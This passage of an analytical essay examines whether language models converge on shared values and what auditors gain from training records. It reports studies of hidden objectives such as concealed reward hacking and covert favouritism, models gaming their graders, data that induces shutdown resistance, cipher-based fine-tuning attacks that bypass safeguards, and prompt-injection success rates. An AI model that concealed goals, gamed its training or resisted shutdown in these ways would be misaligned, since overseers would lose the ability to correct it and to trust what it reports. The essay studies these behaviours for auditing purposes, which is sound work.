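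The order of training could also change how a model described itself while hardly changing how it behaved. Weckauff and colleagues added 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. When these examples came before the harmful advice, the model rated itself as more misaligned but did harm about as often. Putting them after the advice lowered both its self-rating and how often it did harm.

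Similar misconduct may also have different internal causes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that goes with misbehaviour, and compared these directions between models on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The direction in the model trained on bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 to the direction in the model trained on risky financial advice, but −0.04 to the direction in the model trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it misbehave more, whereas removing the medical model's own direction made it misbehave less.

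Weckauff and colleagues report a preliminary result to the contrary. Statistical tools they fitted to detect harmful behaviour in one of their models also worked on the others. The results may conflict because the studies used different models and methods, but nobody has settled this.

Li and colleagues also found that, across 12 combinations of model and training data, trained models usually gave more harmful replies to questions that the original model represented as similar to the harmful training examples. The correlation between a question's distance from those examples and the harmfulness of the reply averaged −0.73, using the best-performing layer of each model. Two models with the same overall rate of misconduct can therefore misbehave on different questions if they were trained on different data.

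### When does a hidden difference matter?

As the argument from multiple realizability holds, different internal arrangements can produce the same value, just as different arrangements of atoms can make the same square peg. But two things that look alike can still differ in their higher-level properties. A wooden peg and a wax peg of the same size will both fail to enter a round hole on a cool morning, but on a hot afternoon someone can push the wax one through. The pegs differed in rigidity even in the morning, when the test was too mild to reveal it.

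A hidden difference between two models is harmless if it doesn't change their choices in the situations that a claim about their values covers. For example, two networks with their neurons in a different order can give identical answers to every prompt. Differences in the internal directions that Li and colleagues studied could also be harmless to a user if the models misbehaved on the same questions. But they would still matter to a developer who hoped to fix both models by removing the same direction.

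By the same test, the harmful models with coherent personas never had quite the same values as those with inverted personas. How a model describes itself is a choice like any other, and the two groups consistently made opposite choices. They were alike only in that both gave harmful advice.

The Democratic-leaning models are a harder case. A value has to be stable, but no value withstands every change to a model's weights. Halving a weight update produces a different model, whose answers don't show that the original lacked the lean. Prompts are better evidence because they put the same model in a new situation, though a model that obeys an order to pick the other answer may be following instructions rather than revealing a weak opinion. Mild prompts that only reported what other people think flipped between 1 and 9 per cent of answers in these groups, so most of the Democratic answers stayed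 the same whatever the first stage had been.

Defenders of the objective view can reply that a finer description of the value solves the problem and lets them keep the principle that real convergence makes the training route irrelevant. If the models still agree under that description, their convergence is real and the principle applies. If they don't, they never converged, and their apparent agreement was no reason to ignore history.

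The reply is sound, but it makes convergence much harder to establish. Matching scores on one survey are no longer enough, because only further tests can show whether the more detailed description fits both models. There is also no natural place to stop adding detail. A description that included every weight would separate almost any two runs, and training history would then matter by definition. Researchers therefore have to choose a level of detail that suits their question, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

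We can explain why the models that had two rounds of demonstrations lean Democratic on the survey by citing the mixture in the second round and largely ignoring the first. But to explain why the lean is so easy to undo in some of them, we have to mention that those models first learned to lean Republican.

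## Are models that agree independent of one another?

All birds inherited feathers from a common ancestor, so the more than 10,000 species of bird don't provide 10,000 separate pieces of evidence that flying animals need feathers. Biologists call a similarity inherited this way a homology. They use "convergence" for similarities that evolved separately, such as the body shapes of sharks and dolphins.

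A shared trait is evidence that a problem determines its solution only if lineages acquired the trait independently. Related species can share a trait simply because they inherited it and none has lost it. When several lineages started without a trait and each acquired it, the problem they all faced is a good candidate explanation. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, though only birds have flight feathers. Flight therefore provides four pieces of evidence, not one for each of the roughly 10,000 bird species.

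The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose the reward has no effect on candour and a base model is as likely to be candid as not. Ten models built on ten unrelated base models would all be candid by luck about once in a thousand times ($0.5^{10}$). Ten models built on one base model, each keeping the base model's preference, would all be candid half the time. Their agreement would therefore be almost no evidence about the reward's effect, even though it looks the same as agreement among models with unrelated bases.

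### How models become related

Models that share a base model are the most closely related. Developers often fine-tune a published model, such as a Llama or a Qwen, instead of training their own, and the fine-tuned model can keep preferences that the base model already had.

Models can also learn from each other's outputs. In Liu and colleagues' study, student models picked up a political lean from their teacher models' answers to unrelated questions, much as bacteria can pick up genes directly from bacteria of other species. A family tree that shows only descent would miss such transfers.

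Shared web text is harder to classify. Two models that start from different random weights and train on the same text have reached their values separately, in that neither got them from the other, but any opinion both took from the same essays is inherited. Whether the models count as independent depends on the question. Their agreement is good evidence that the starting weights don't matter, because for that question the text is a fixed condition, like the conditions in Fisher's argument. But if the question is whether a reward for honesty would make any model honest, the shared text is a rival explanation that their agreement can't rule out.

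### Larger models, more similar preferences

The best-known evidence that models converge on values comes from *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to compare them in pairs. Testing every pair would have taken about 125,000 comparisons per model, so they used a procedure that picked the most informative pairs. The fit described earlier then produced an average utility for each outcome, separately for each model.

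They compared two models' lists, $u$ and $v$, by their cosine similarity,

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

With three outcomes, the lists (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1) have a similarity of 1, because the second model has the same preferences at half the strength. The lists (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) have a similarity of 0.5.

The researchers used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a measure of scale. Models with higher scores tended to have substantially more similar utilities, including across different model families. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the utilities varied within each group. This variation fell as scores rose.

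Some of the increase could come from better measurement. The smaller models were less decisive and contradicted themselves more, so their utilities are noisier, and noise makes two lists look less alike. By the formula Chang and colleagues used for refusals, two models with a true similarity of 0.8 would have a measured similarity of only 0.4 if each list had a reliability of 0.5. With a reliability of 0.95, it would be 0.76. Measured similarity could therefore nearly double with size even if the underlying preferences were no closer. Separating the two effects would require a comparison corrected for reliability.

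Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the convergence is real and that pretraining on overlapping data drives it. As models grow, they tend to represent facts about the world in similar ways, and they may evaluate outcomes in similar ways too. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it by training models on different text.

If they are right, the result supports the broad objective and counts against the narrow one. Small and large language models minimise much the same pretraining loss, so the loss alone can't explain why only the large ones agree. It also wouldn't be enough to make large models agree if they learned from different text. The explanation would be the loss together with the data and enough capacity to learn from it, which is a version of the broad objective.

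### A second survey of values

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 models with everyday requests for advice. They took 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. People then rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, with about 46 raters per reply.

The raters also filled in a standard questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, power and tradition. If people who cared more about tradition tended to identify with a reply, that reply became a test item for tradition. Each model then rated the replies in the same way. Its score for a value is its average rating on that value's items minus its average rating on all items.

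Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Larger models' scores varied more across the ten values, which may seem to contradict the finding that larger models are more alike.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of variation. Han and colleagues found that larger models within a family have more pronounced priorities, while Mazeika and colleagues examined whether priorities are the same from one model to the next. Suppose two small models score 0 on both benevolence and power, and two large models score +1 on benevolence and −1 on power. Each large model's scores differ more across values than a small model's do, yet the two large models agree with each other perfectly.

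The two groups also explain the shared pattern differently. Han and colleagues think it probably comes from instruction tuning and safety training, which favour socially desirable answers. That would slightly support the narrow view, because similar rewards would be producing similar values. Neither study separates the two explanations, because most of the models were trained on overlapping text and also had similar post-training.

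### Tighter clusters within a family

A third survey shows how easily related models can inflate a count. Zhang and colleagues also used Schwartz's ten values, but drew their questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They plotted each model's answers as a cloud of points and sorted the poll's human respondents into five types. The rarest type, about a tenth of respondents, scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

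Nine of the 12 models that the paper lists as closed-source are closest to this rare type, but six of those nine are GPT models from OpenAI. Only three of the six developers have all their listed models in that group. Anthropic has one of its two models there, and Google and ByteDance have none. Even models from different developers may not be independent, since they could have been trained on the same web pages or on each other's outputs.

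Zhang and colleagues also followed three families through successive releases: GPT-2 to GPT-5, Qwen-7B to Qwen3-8B, and Llama-7B to Llama 3.1-8B. In each family, the cloud of answers became denser, meaning that later models each answered more consistently. Models that are each consistent can still differ from one another, and they found that successive releases in a family had divergent profiles.

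Even if successive models had ended up with the same values, they would be poor evidence of convergence. A developer usually carries over data, methods and staff from one release to the next, and may train the new model on the old one's outputs. A value that persists from one GPT model to another is therefore more like an inherited trait than an independent result.

The study's comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning complicate Han and colleagues' explanation. Tuning moved the centre of the cloud in every family tested, but in different directions. For Qwen, the centre moved almost directly towards the average human respondent, while for early Llama models it moved well off that line. So if post-training makes models alike, it doesn't do so by moving them all in the same direction.

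The shared profile also depends on the test. Two studies used the same ten value categories but found different priorities. The dominant values in the GPT models Zhang and colleagues tested were mostly stimulation, self-direction and hedonism, whereas Han and colleagues found that most models put benevolence, security and self-direction first. Models may agree on a test partly because they all react the same way to its wording, and that reaction may not carry over to other situations.

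### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six commercial models write down their own values rather than answer a questionnaire. He gave them tools to edit their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The prompt began empty. In each round, the model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then adopted it, discarded it or declared the work finished.

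The model had no goal in some runs, was asked to make itself happier in others, and was asked to make itself better in the rest. Each model had three runs of each kind, for a total of 54 across all models. Another language model then labelled the values endorsed in the first and last prompts.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model, but all three were already in the first prompts. Helpfulness narrowly missed this threshold because GPT-4o embraced it in only four runs. Four models also stated certain values in markedly more runs than any other model did.

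| Model | Values specific to it |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Humility about what it knows |
| GPT-4o | Care, collaboration, growth |
| GPT-5.1 | Users' autonomy, craft |
| Grok-4 | Playfulness, safety |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None |
| Gemini-3 Pro | None |

To compare whole prompts, Stroganov searched the final versions for words from 14 groups, such as honesty, care and creativity. The overlap between two prompts is the number of groups found in both divided by the number found in at least one. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and clarity, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

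Prompts by the same model overlapped by 0.59 on average, and prompts by different models by 0.48. When Stroganov shuffled the model labels at random, prompts with the same label overlapped by only 0.49 on average, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Overlap between prompts by the same model ranged from 0.77 for GPT-5.1 to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of whose final prompts was only eight words long.

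These figures are better evidence for a separate pattern in each model than for a single shared attractor. The overlap of 0.48 between models is about what we would expect if each prompt mentioned nine of the 14 groups at random. The three values common to every model are stronger evidence of a shared core, but anyone asked to describe a good assistant might write something close to "be honest, clear and curious".

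The study also did not test for attractors in the strict sense, because that requires a range of starting points and every run started from the same empty prompt. The weights never changed, so nine runs of one model are nine samples of behaviour from a single training history. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without a self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to the other models' answers, though for Grok-4 the margin was only 0.03. The rewriting seems mainly to have brought out tendencies that training had already produced.

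The prompts also record only a model's stated values. One GPT-4o run produced 101 versions and kept the vocabulary of the shared values throughout. Stroganov compared GPT-4o's answers before and after 20 of its changes, with GPT-4o itself as the judge, and it showed no reliable preference for either answer for any change.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Models can become related through training data that appears to have nothing to do with values. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the transfer worked as long as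 the teacher and student shared a base model.

A toy model with two weights helps explain why a common starting point matters. The sum of the weights determines which numbers the model writes, and the first weight alone determines how much it likes cats. The base model is at (0, 0). Someone makes a teacher by raising the first weight to 1, which also raises the sum to 1. A student that starts at (0, 0) and learns to match the teacher's numbers raises both weights equally, as in the earlier two-weight example. It ends at (0.5, 0.5), with half of the teacher's liking for cats. A student that starts at (2, 0) has to lower its sum to match the same numbers, so it ends at (1.5, −0.5) and likes cats less than before.

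Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that imitating a teacher moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between a Qwen and an OLMo model in either direction. After training on the OLMo teacher's numbers, the Qwen student chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent.

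Shared starting weights help a great deal but aren't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with small Pythia models, including some of the PolyPythias, whose starting weights and data order they could vary separately. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The table shows how many students became more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how much those students typically gained over their controls.

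| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The last column leaves out the students that didn't beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect. Still, far more students beat every control than expected by chance, even when both factors differed. In OLMo models, the median gain was 9.6 points between copies of one model and 2.1 to 3.4 points in every other case, and a shared start helped no more than shared text. Tang and colleagues also found a little transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

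Liking an animal is a very simple preference, and honesty may not pass through numbers as easily. But the result casts doubt on checking for independence by searching the training data for the value in question. Two models could agree because both learned from outputs of the same related model, even if every example looked neutral. Removing explicit opinions from the data would not make them independent. Choosing models from different families would not be enough either if one had trained on the other's ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered text.

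### What a fair test would need

A fair test of convergence would start by removing these connections. The models would need separate random starting weights, no training on each other's outputs, and training text with no documents in common. Preferably, that text would date from before chatbot writing became common on the web.

A test would have to vary the reward as well as the text. Suppose researchers prepare two separate bodies of text, A and B, and two rewards, one for candour and one for pleasing the user. They train several models with different seeds on each of the four combinations. If the reward explains a preference for candour, models with the same reward should agree whether they learned from A or B. If the text explains it, models with the same text should agree under either reward. A test with only one reward couldn't distinguish a value that the reward produced from one that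 every model would have had anyway.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Christian and colleagues varied the base model but not the preference data, and Chang and colleagues varied the text but not the kind of post-training. Neither experiment crossed different texts with different rewards.

The researchers would also have to choose the test questions in advance, use several kinds of test, and correct for how reliably each model answers. Four models from one developer should count as one lineage unless their training histories show otherwise.

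Complete independence would still be impossible, because people wrote both bodies of text, and people everywhere praise honesty. Agreement across A and B could show that a reward for candour produces candid models from many kinds of human writing, but not that it would produce candour in a system that had learned nothing from humans.

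## What an auditor needs to know about training

An auditor who asks whether two models share a base model is using their training history as evidence rather than to explain a value. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a shared pretraining run was good evidence of similar refusals, although nobody could say what in the run had produced them. Conversely, if thousands of tests have already shown that a model flatters people, identifying the reward that caused the flattery explains it but doesn't make it any more certain that the model does it.

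Training history can be evidence of how a model will behave, even for an auditor who has its weights. The weights fix how the model answers, whatever happened in training, but the auditor still doesn't know what it will say to every prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 models in 10,000 secretly favour one company, and that a suspicious file is in the training data of 60 of those 100 models and 297 of the rest. Finding the file raises the chance that a model is biased from 1 per cent to 60/357, or about 17 per cent. If the auditor then runs enough tests to settle whether the model is biased, the file adds nothing to the answer, though it may have prompted the right tests.

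How much history an auditor needs therefore depends on what the audit is for.

### What does this checkpoint value now?

In principle, an auditor can determine whether a model has a given value without knowing its training history, because the swamp model would pass and fail the same tests as its trained double. But it is hard to know which tests to run, especially if the model conceals the value.

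In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in how it is scored, and trained it to conceal this. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of the four found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. So a blind audit can work, but this result doesn't show how much access to the training data helped. The teams differed in skill and luck as well as in access, and separating the value of the data from that of the weights would take many teams, some with only one of the two.

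Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, a language model that can repeat an audit many times. They trained 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess. After each audit the investigator made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

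The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second model write many plain-text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well.

One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it. When the investigator used a tool that made the audited model write the user's side of conversations, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model had in effect reproduced part of its training data, which a training record would have supplied directly.

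The method of training also affected how easy the models were to audit. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent of the time with the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An audit that finds nothing is therefore less reassuring for models in the hardest group. If an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that probability to 33 per cent for a model in the easiest group but only to 44 per cent for one in the hardest. An auditor therefore has to know something about a model's training to interpret a clean result, even when the question is only about the present.

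None of the tools in AuditBench gave the investigator the training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) varied access to data in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and an attacker can use this service to remove the model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues collected eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, then had a language model audit each one 20 times and give a risk score each time. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of an attack scores higher than one of a harmless job, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

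| What the auditor could use | AUROC | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Data and questions | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Data, questions and requests adapted to the suspected attack | 0.865 | 47.7% |

Questioning the model without seeing its training data was nearly useless because many of the attacks work only for users who know a trick. In one attack, the customer's data taught the model a cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to requests written in it. An auditor that could read the data learned the cipher from three examples, so it knew to ask in cipher how to make a bomb, and the model answered.

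These figures are rough. Each set-up had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. The auditor could question the models but not examine their weights, and the data came from one short fine-tuning job rather than a whole training history. No experiment has yet varied access to weights and access to data together, so we don't know how much either adds to the other.

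Reading the data also has limits. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 data sets that look ordinary but cause an unwanted behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers read examples from 64 data sets and tried to predict a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues were looking for surprising effects, so the effects of other data may be easier to predict. Still, a developer who reads the data and sees nothing wrong has rather weak evidence that the model is fine.

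*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a way to check a data set before training a model on it, without relying on reading the data. The auditor summarises the data set by the internal activity it produces in the model, adds that pattern to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and looks for unwanted answers.

A developer can also review how the model behaved during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy whatever was grading it, in ways that departed from what the task required. This gave the researchers something specific to look for, though it doesn't establish that the finished model values good grades over good work. They found similar unspoken reasoning in the model's internal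 activity, but no increase in unwanted behaviour. Another Claude model, asked by Anthropic to check a draft of the assessment, pointed out that none of the tests were designed specifically to detect behaviour aimed at gaming training.

### Will the value last?

An auditor can test how well a value survives further training by training a copy of the checkpoint. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misconduct. The test required the ability to train the model but no knowledge of how it had become malicious.

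Training history helps an auditor choose among many possible tests. Liu and colleagues' models had similar political leans, but the leans diverged when the researchers halved the last update. A record that a lean had changed direction late in training would have given an auditor reason to suspect that it was fragile and to try that test, but only the test could confirm the suspicion.

New inputs raise the same problem, because nobody can try them all. Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to produce one kind of behaviour, and a model can learn a collection's accidental features along with the intended behaviour. For instance, if the prompts in a coding collection are unusually formal, the model may start answering formal requests with code. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 +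 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model had the sum right, but something about the question had triggered its habit of correcting people.

Murray and colleagues found such failures in commercial models without seeing the models' training data. Their program wrote hundreds of prompts that combined features such as language and subject, and kept reusing the features that led to the worst replies. Most of the failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. So an auditor can discover through testing alone that a behaviour occurs in situations where it shouldn't.

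Training data makes it easier to predict where else a misplaced behaviour will appear. Murray and colleagues searched Tülu 3's publicly released demonstrations for features that accompanied the misplaced behaviour. This kind of search yields claims such as "when the prompt has this feature, the model does that", which an auditor can check on fresh prompts. The auditor might find, for example, that a model is honest about business plans only when the prompt resembles those in its demonstrations.

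### Would a retrained model have it too?

Developers replace their models every few months, so an auditor's report may be out of date soon after it appears. Even thorough tests of one checkpoint can't show what another training run would produce, since runs on the same data differed in refusal.

To claim that a finding will survive retraining, an auditor needs several training runs that differ in whatever the retraining will change. A few post-training runs with different seeds may be enough if the developer plans to keep the base model and repeat only post-training, but not if it plans to use a new base model. This requirement is the first of the five conditions for leaving history out of an explanation, applied to an audit.

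Training records can help an auditor predict which habits a later model will pick up. Ye and colleagues used a small model with 1.7 billion weights to search for their data sets, and many of the sets had the same side effect in models of other families and sizes. An auditor who traces a bad habit to such a data set therefore has some reason to expect it in any later model trained on the same data. The size of the effect could still vary, and Ye and colleagues kept only data sets that had worked at least once. Some details, such as which of two similar requests a model refuses, may not be traceable to any data set.

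### Which decision would remove it?

A developer who wants to remove a value needs to find a difference-maker, something whose change would change the value. Tracing the value to a source is a different task, and a study from August 2026 shows how much their results can differ.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in models trained on harmful advice. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, and compared these models with harmless ones trained on good advice about the same subjects. The harmful training had strengthened features connected with sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to get round a model's restrictions.

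The researchers then tested whether these features affected behaviour by strengthening them one at a time in the harmless models. Strengthening a single feature made Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, give misaligned replies 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after the harmful training. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. So at least some of the features they identified make a difference to whether a model misbehaves.

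Next, they asked what sort of text the features came from. For each feature, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly the documents activated it. The top documents included profiles of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical political blogs. Such documents are a plausible source of the features, and a developer might conclude that the remedy is to remove them from the training data.

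Vetter and colleagues tested part of that idea by fine-tuning models on 1,000 top-ranked documents, each cleaned up and paired with a suitable prompt. The highest rate of misaligned replies was 4.6 per cent, in a version of Gemma 3 that was incoherent 32 per cent of the time. Then they had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs produced misaligned replies 10.4 per cent of the time and incoherent ones less than 10 per cent of the time. Synthetic pairs inspired by random documents produced misaligned replies 4.0 per cent of the time.

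The comparison with random documents shows that the subject matter made a difference. But it was not enough, because human-written text on the same subjects had little effect. The form of the replies or the way a language model phrases things must matter too, but the experiment doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues also found that data written by people rarely produced broad misalignment.

Fine-tuning a finished model on documents is very different from removing them from pretraining, so the web documents may still have helped form the features. The models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a substitute collection, and the documents they found may not have been in the original data. Even if they were, removing a thousand documents about villains might change nothing, because the web has many more. The documents would then be like Jackson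 and Pettit's molecule, a real cause with many substitutes. Pretraining with and without such documents would test this directly, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford it.

Developers can run such tests more easily than outsiders, but they don't always do so. OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery by withdrawing the whole update. The withdrawal shows that something in the update was responsible, but not whether removing the thumbs-up reward alone would have been enough.

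OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a stranger habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin", in more detail. Use of the word rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of replies but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per reply with that personality as without it. OpenAI then compared replies that contained creature words with replies to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets examined.

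The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also increased in replies without that personality, at nearly the same relative rate. According to OpenAI, the habit spread within the model during reinforcement learning, and developers then used some of the model's replies as demonstrations for later training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but both its demonstrations and its replies contained many mentions of goblins.

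This is a good piece of detective work, and nobody could have done it from a finished checkpoint. It also shows why the decision that started a habit may not be the one to reverse. Once goblins were in the demonstrations, removing the reward would not have kept them out of the next model. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words from the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, however, and the account gives no results for a model trained after both changes. The explanation is convincing, but the decisive test is missing. (A fondness for goblins is hardly a value, although a preference for one political party could spread by the same route.)

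Claude Opus 4.8 comes closer to that test. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic dropped the part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile AI agents, after finding that it contributed to dishonesty. The new model was more honest on most of Anthropic's measures, and its overconfidence fell tenfold on one of them. But it was easier to trick with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. In one coding test with the product's extra safeguards switched off, single attacks succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.7. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that removing the training probably also caused this weakness.

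We would expect both effects if the dropped training had mattered. But the two models also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dropping it. A cleaner test would train two versions of Opus 4.8 from the same base model, one with the business training and one without, and compare their honesty and resistance to tricks.

### Who answers for it?

Responsibility depends on what people decided, what they knew at the time and what they could have found out. The weights don't record any of this. Two developers could release identical models with the same fault, one after ignoring a clear warning and the other after careful testing that happened to miss it, and no test of the models could distinguish the two cases.

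A person can also be responsible for an outcome without having made a difference to it. If two managers each approve a harmful data set and either approval would have been enough, neither decision made a difference, but an inquiry into who was responsible has to consider both. An auditor who is looking for the best way to fix the model can leave the second approval out.

If specialists can barely beat guessing when they predict a data set's effects from reading it, as Ye and colleagues found, it seems harsh to blame a developer for not foreseeing them. It is more reasonable to blame a developer who never tested the finished model, or who was warned and released it anyway. For the flattering version of GPT-4o, the important record is what the uneasy expert testers reported and why the company overruled them.

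Chance doesn't completely excuse a model's developer. Rounding errors during training may lead one model to accept a harmful request that another model trained the same way refuses. Although nobody chooses these errors, the developer decides whether to release a model from a process that varies in this way, and how much to test it first.

### Is it enough to test the checkpoint?

Developers publish far more about how their models behave than about how they trained them. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.8 runs to more than 200 pages, but its section on training data and process takes up less than one. That section gives the broad types of data (public web text, public and private data sets, and text generated by other models), describes the company's web crawler, and mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". It doesn't list the rewards, the order of the training stages, the random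 seeds or any other training runs. The account's review of training transcripts is more informative, but readers get only Anthropic's summary. Full releases like Olmo 3's are still rare.

The cost of storage doesn't justify keeping so few records. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the largest Olmo 3 model takes up 64 gigabytes, so a thousand of them would fit in 64 terabytes. Storing enough to resume training from any of them would take several times as much space, but would still be cheap compared with the training itself. Logs of decisions take up even less space than checkpoints. Repeating training runs to find out what made a difference is far more expensive, but developers could be required to keep records without being required to repeat runs.

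Sharing records carries more serious risks. Training data can contain private information and trade secrets, and details of how a safeguard works can help someone defeat it. When Anthropic had its other model check the draft assessment, the resulting review cited two of these risks, commercial sensitivity and help to people seeking to misuse the model, as reasons for leaving things out. These risks are a reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason not to show records to an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential.

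The best argument for ignoring the records is that behaviour is what matters to users and records can mislead. Developers write down what they intended a data set to do, but Murray and colleagues' examples show models picking up something else. A clean-looking history might also make an auditor complacent. Testing is enough for an obvious behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits using ordinary chat alone.

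The argument is much weaker for behaviour that appears only under special conditions. A model trained with the cipher attack would pass almost any general test, and reading the training data is the quickest way to discover the cipher. Testing one checkpoint also can't show what a retrained model will do, which of several decisions to reverse, or who ignored a warning. A developer who discards the records may be able to retrain and test again, at great expense, but can't recover what people knew when they approved the release.
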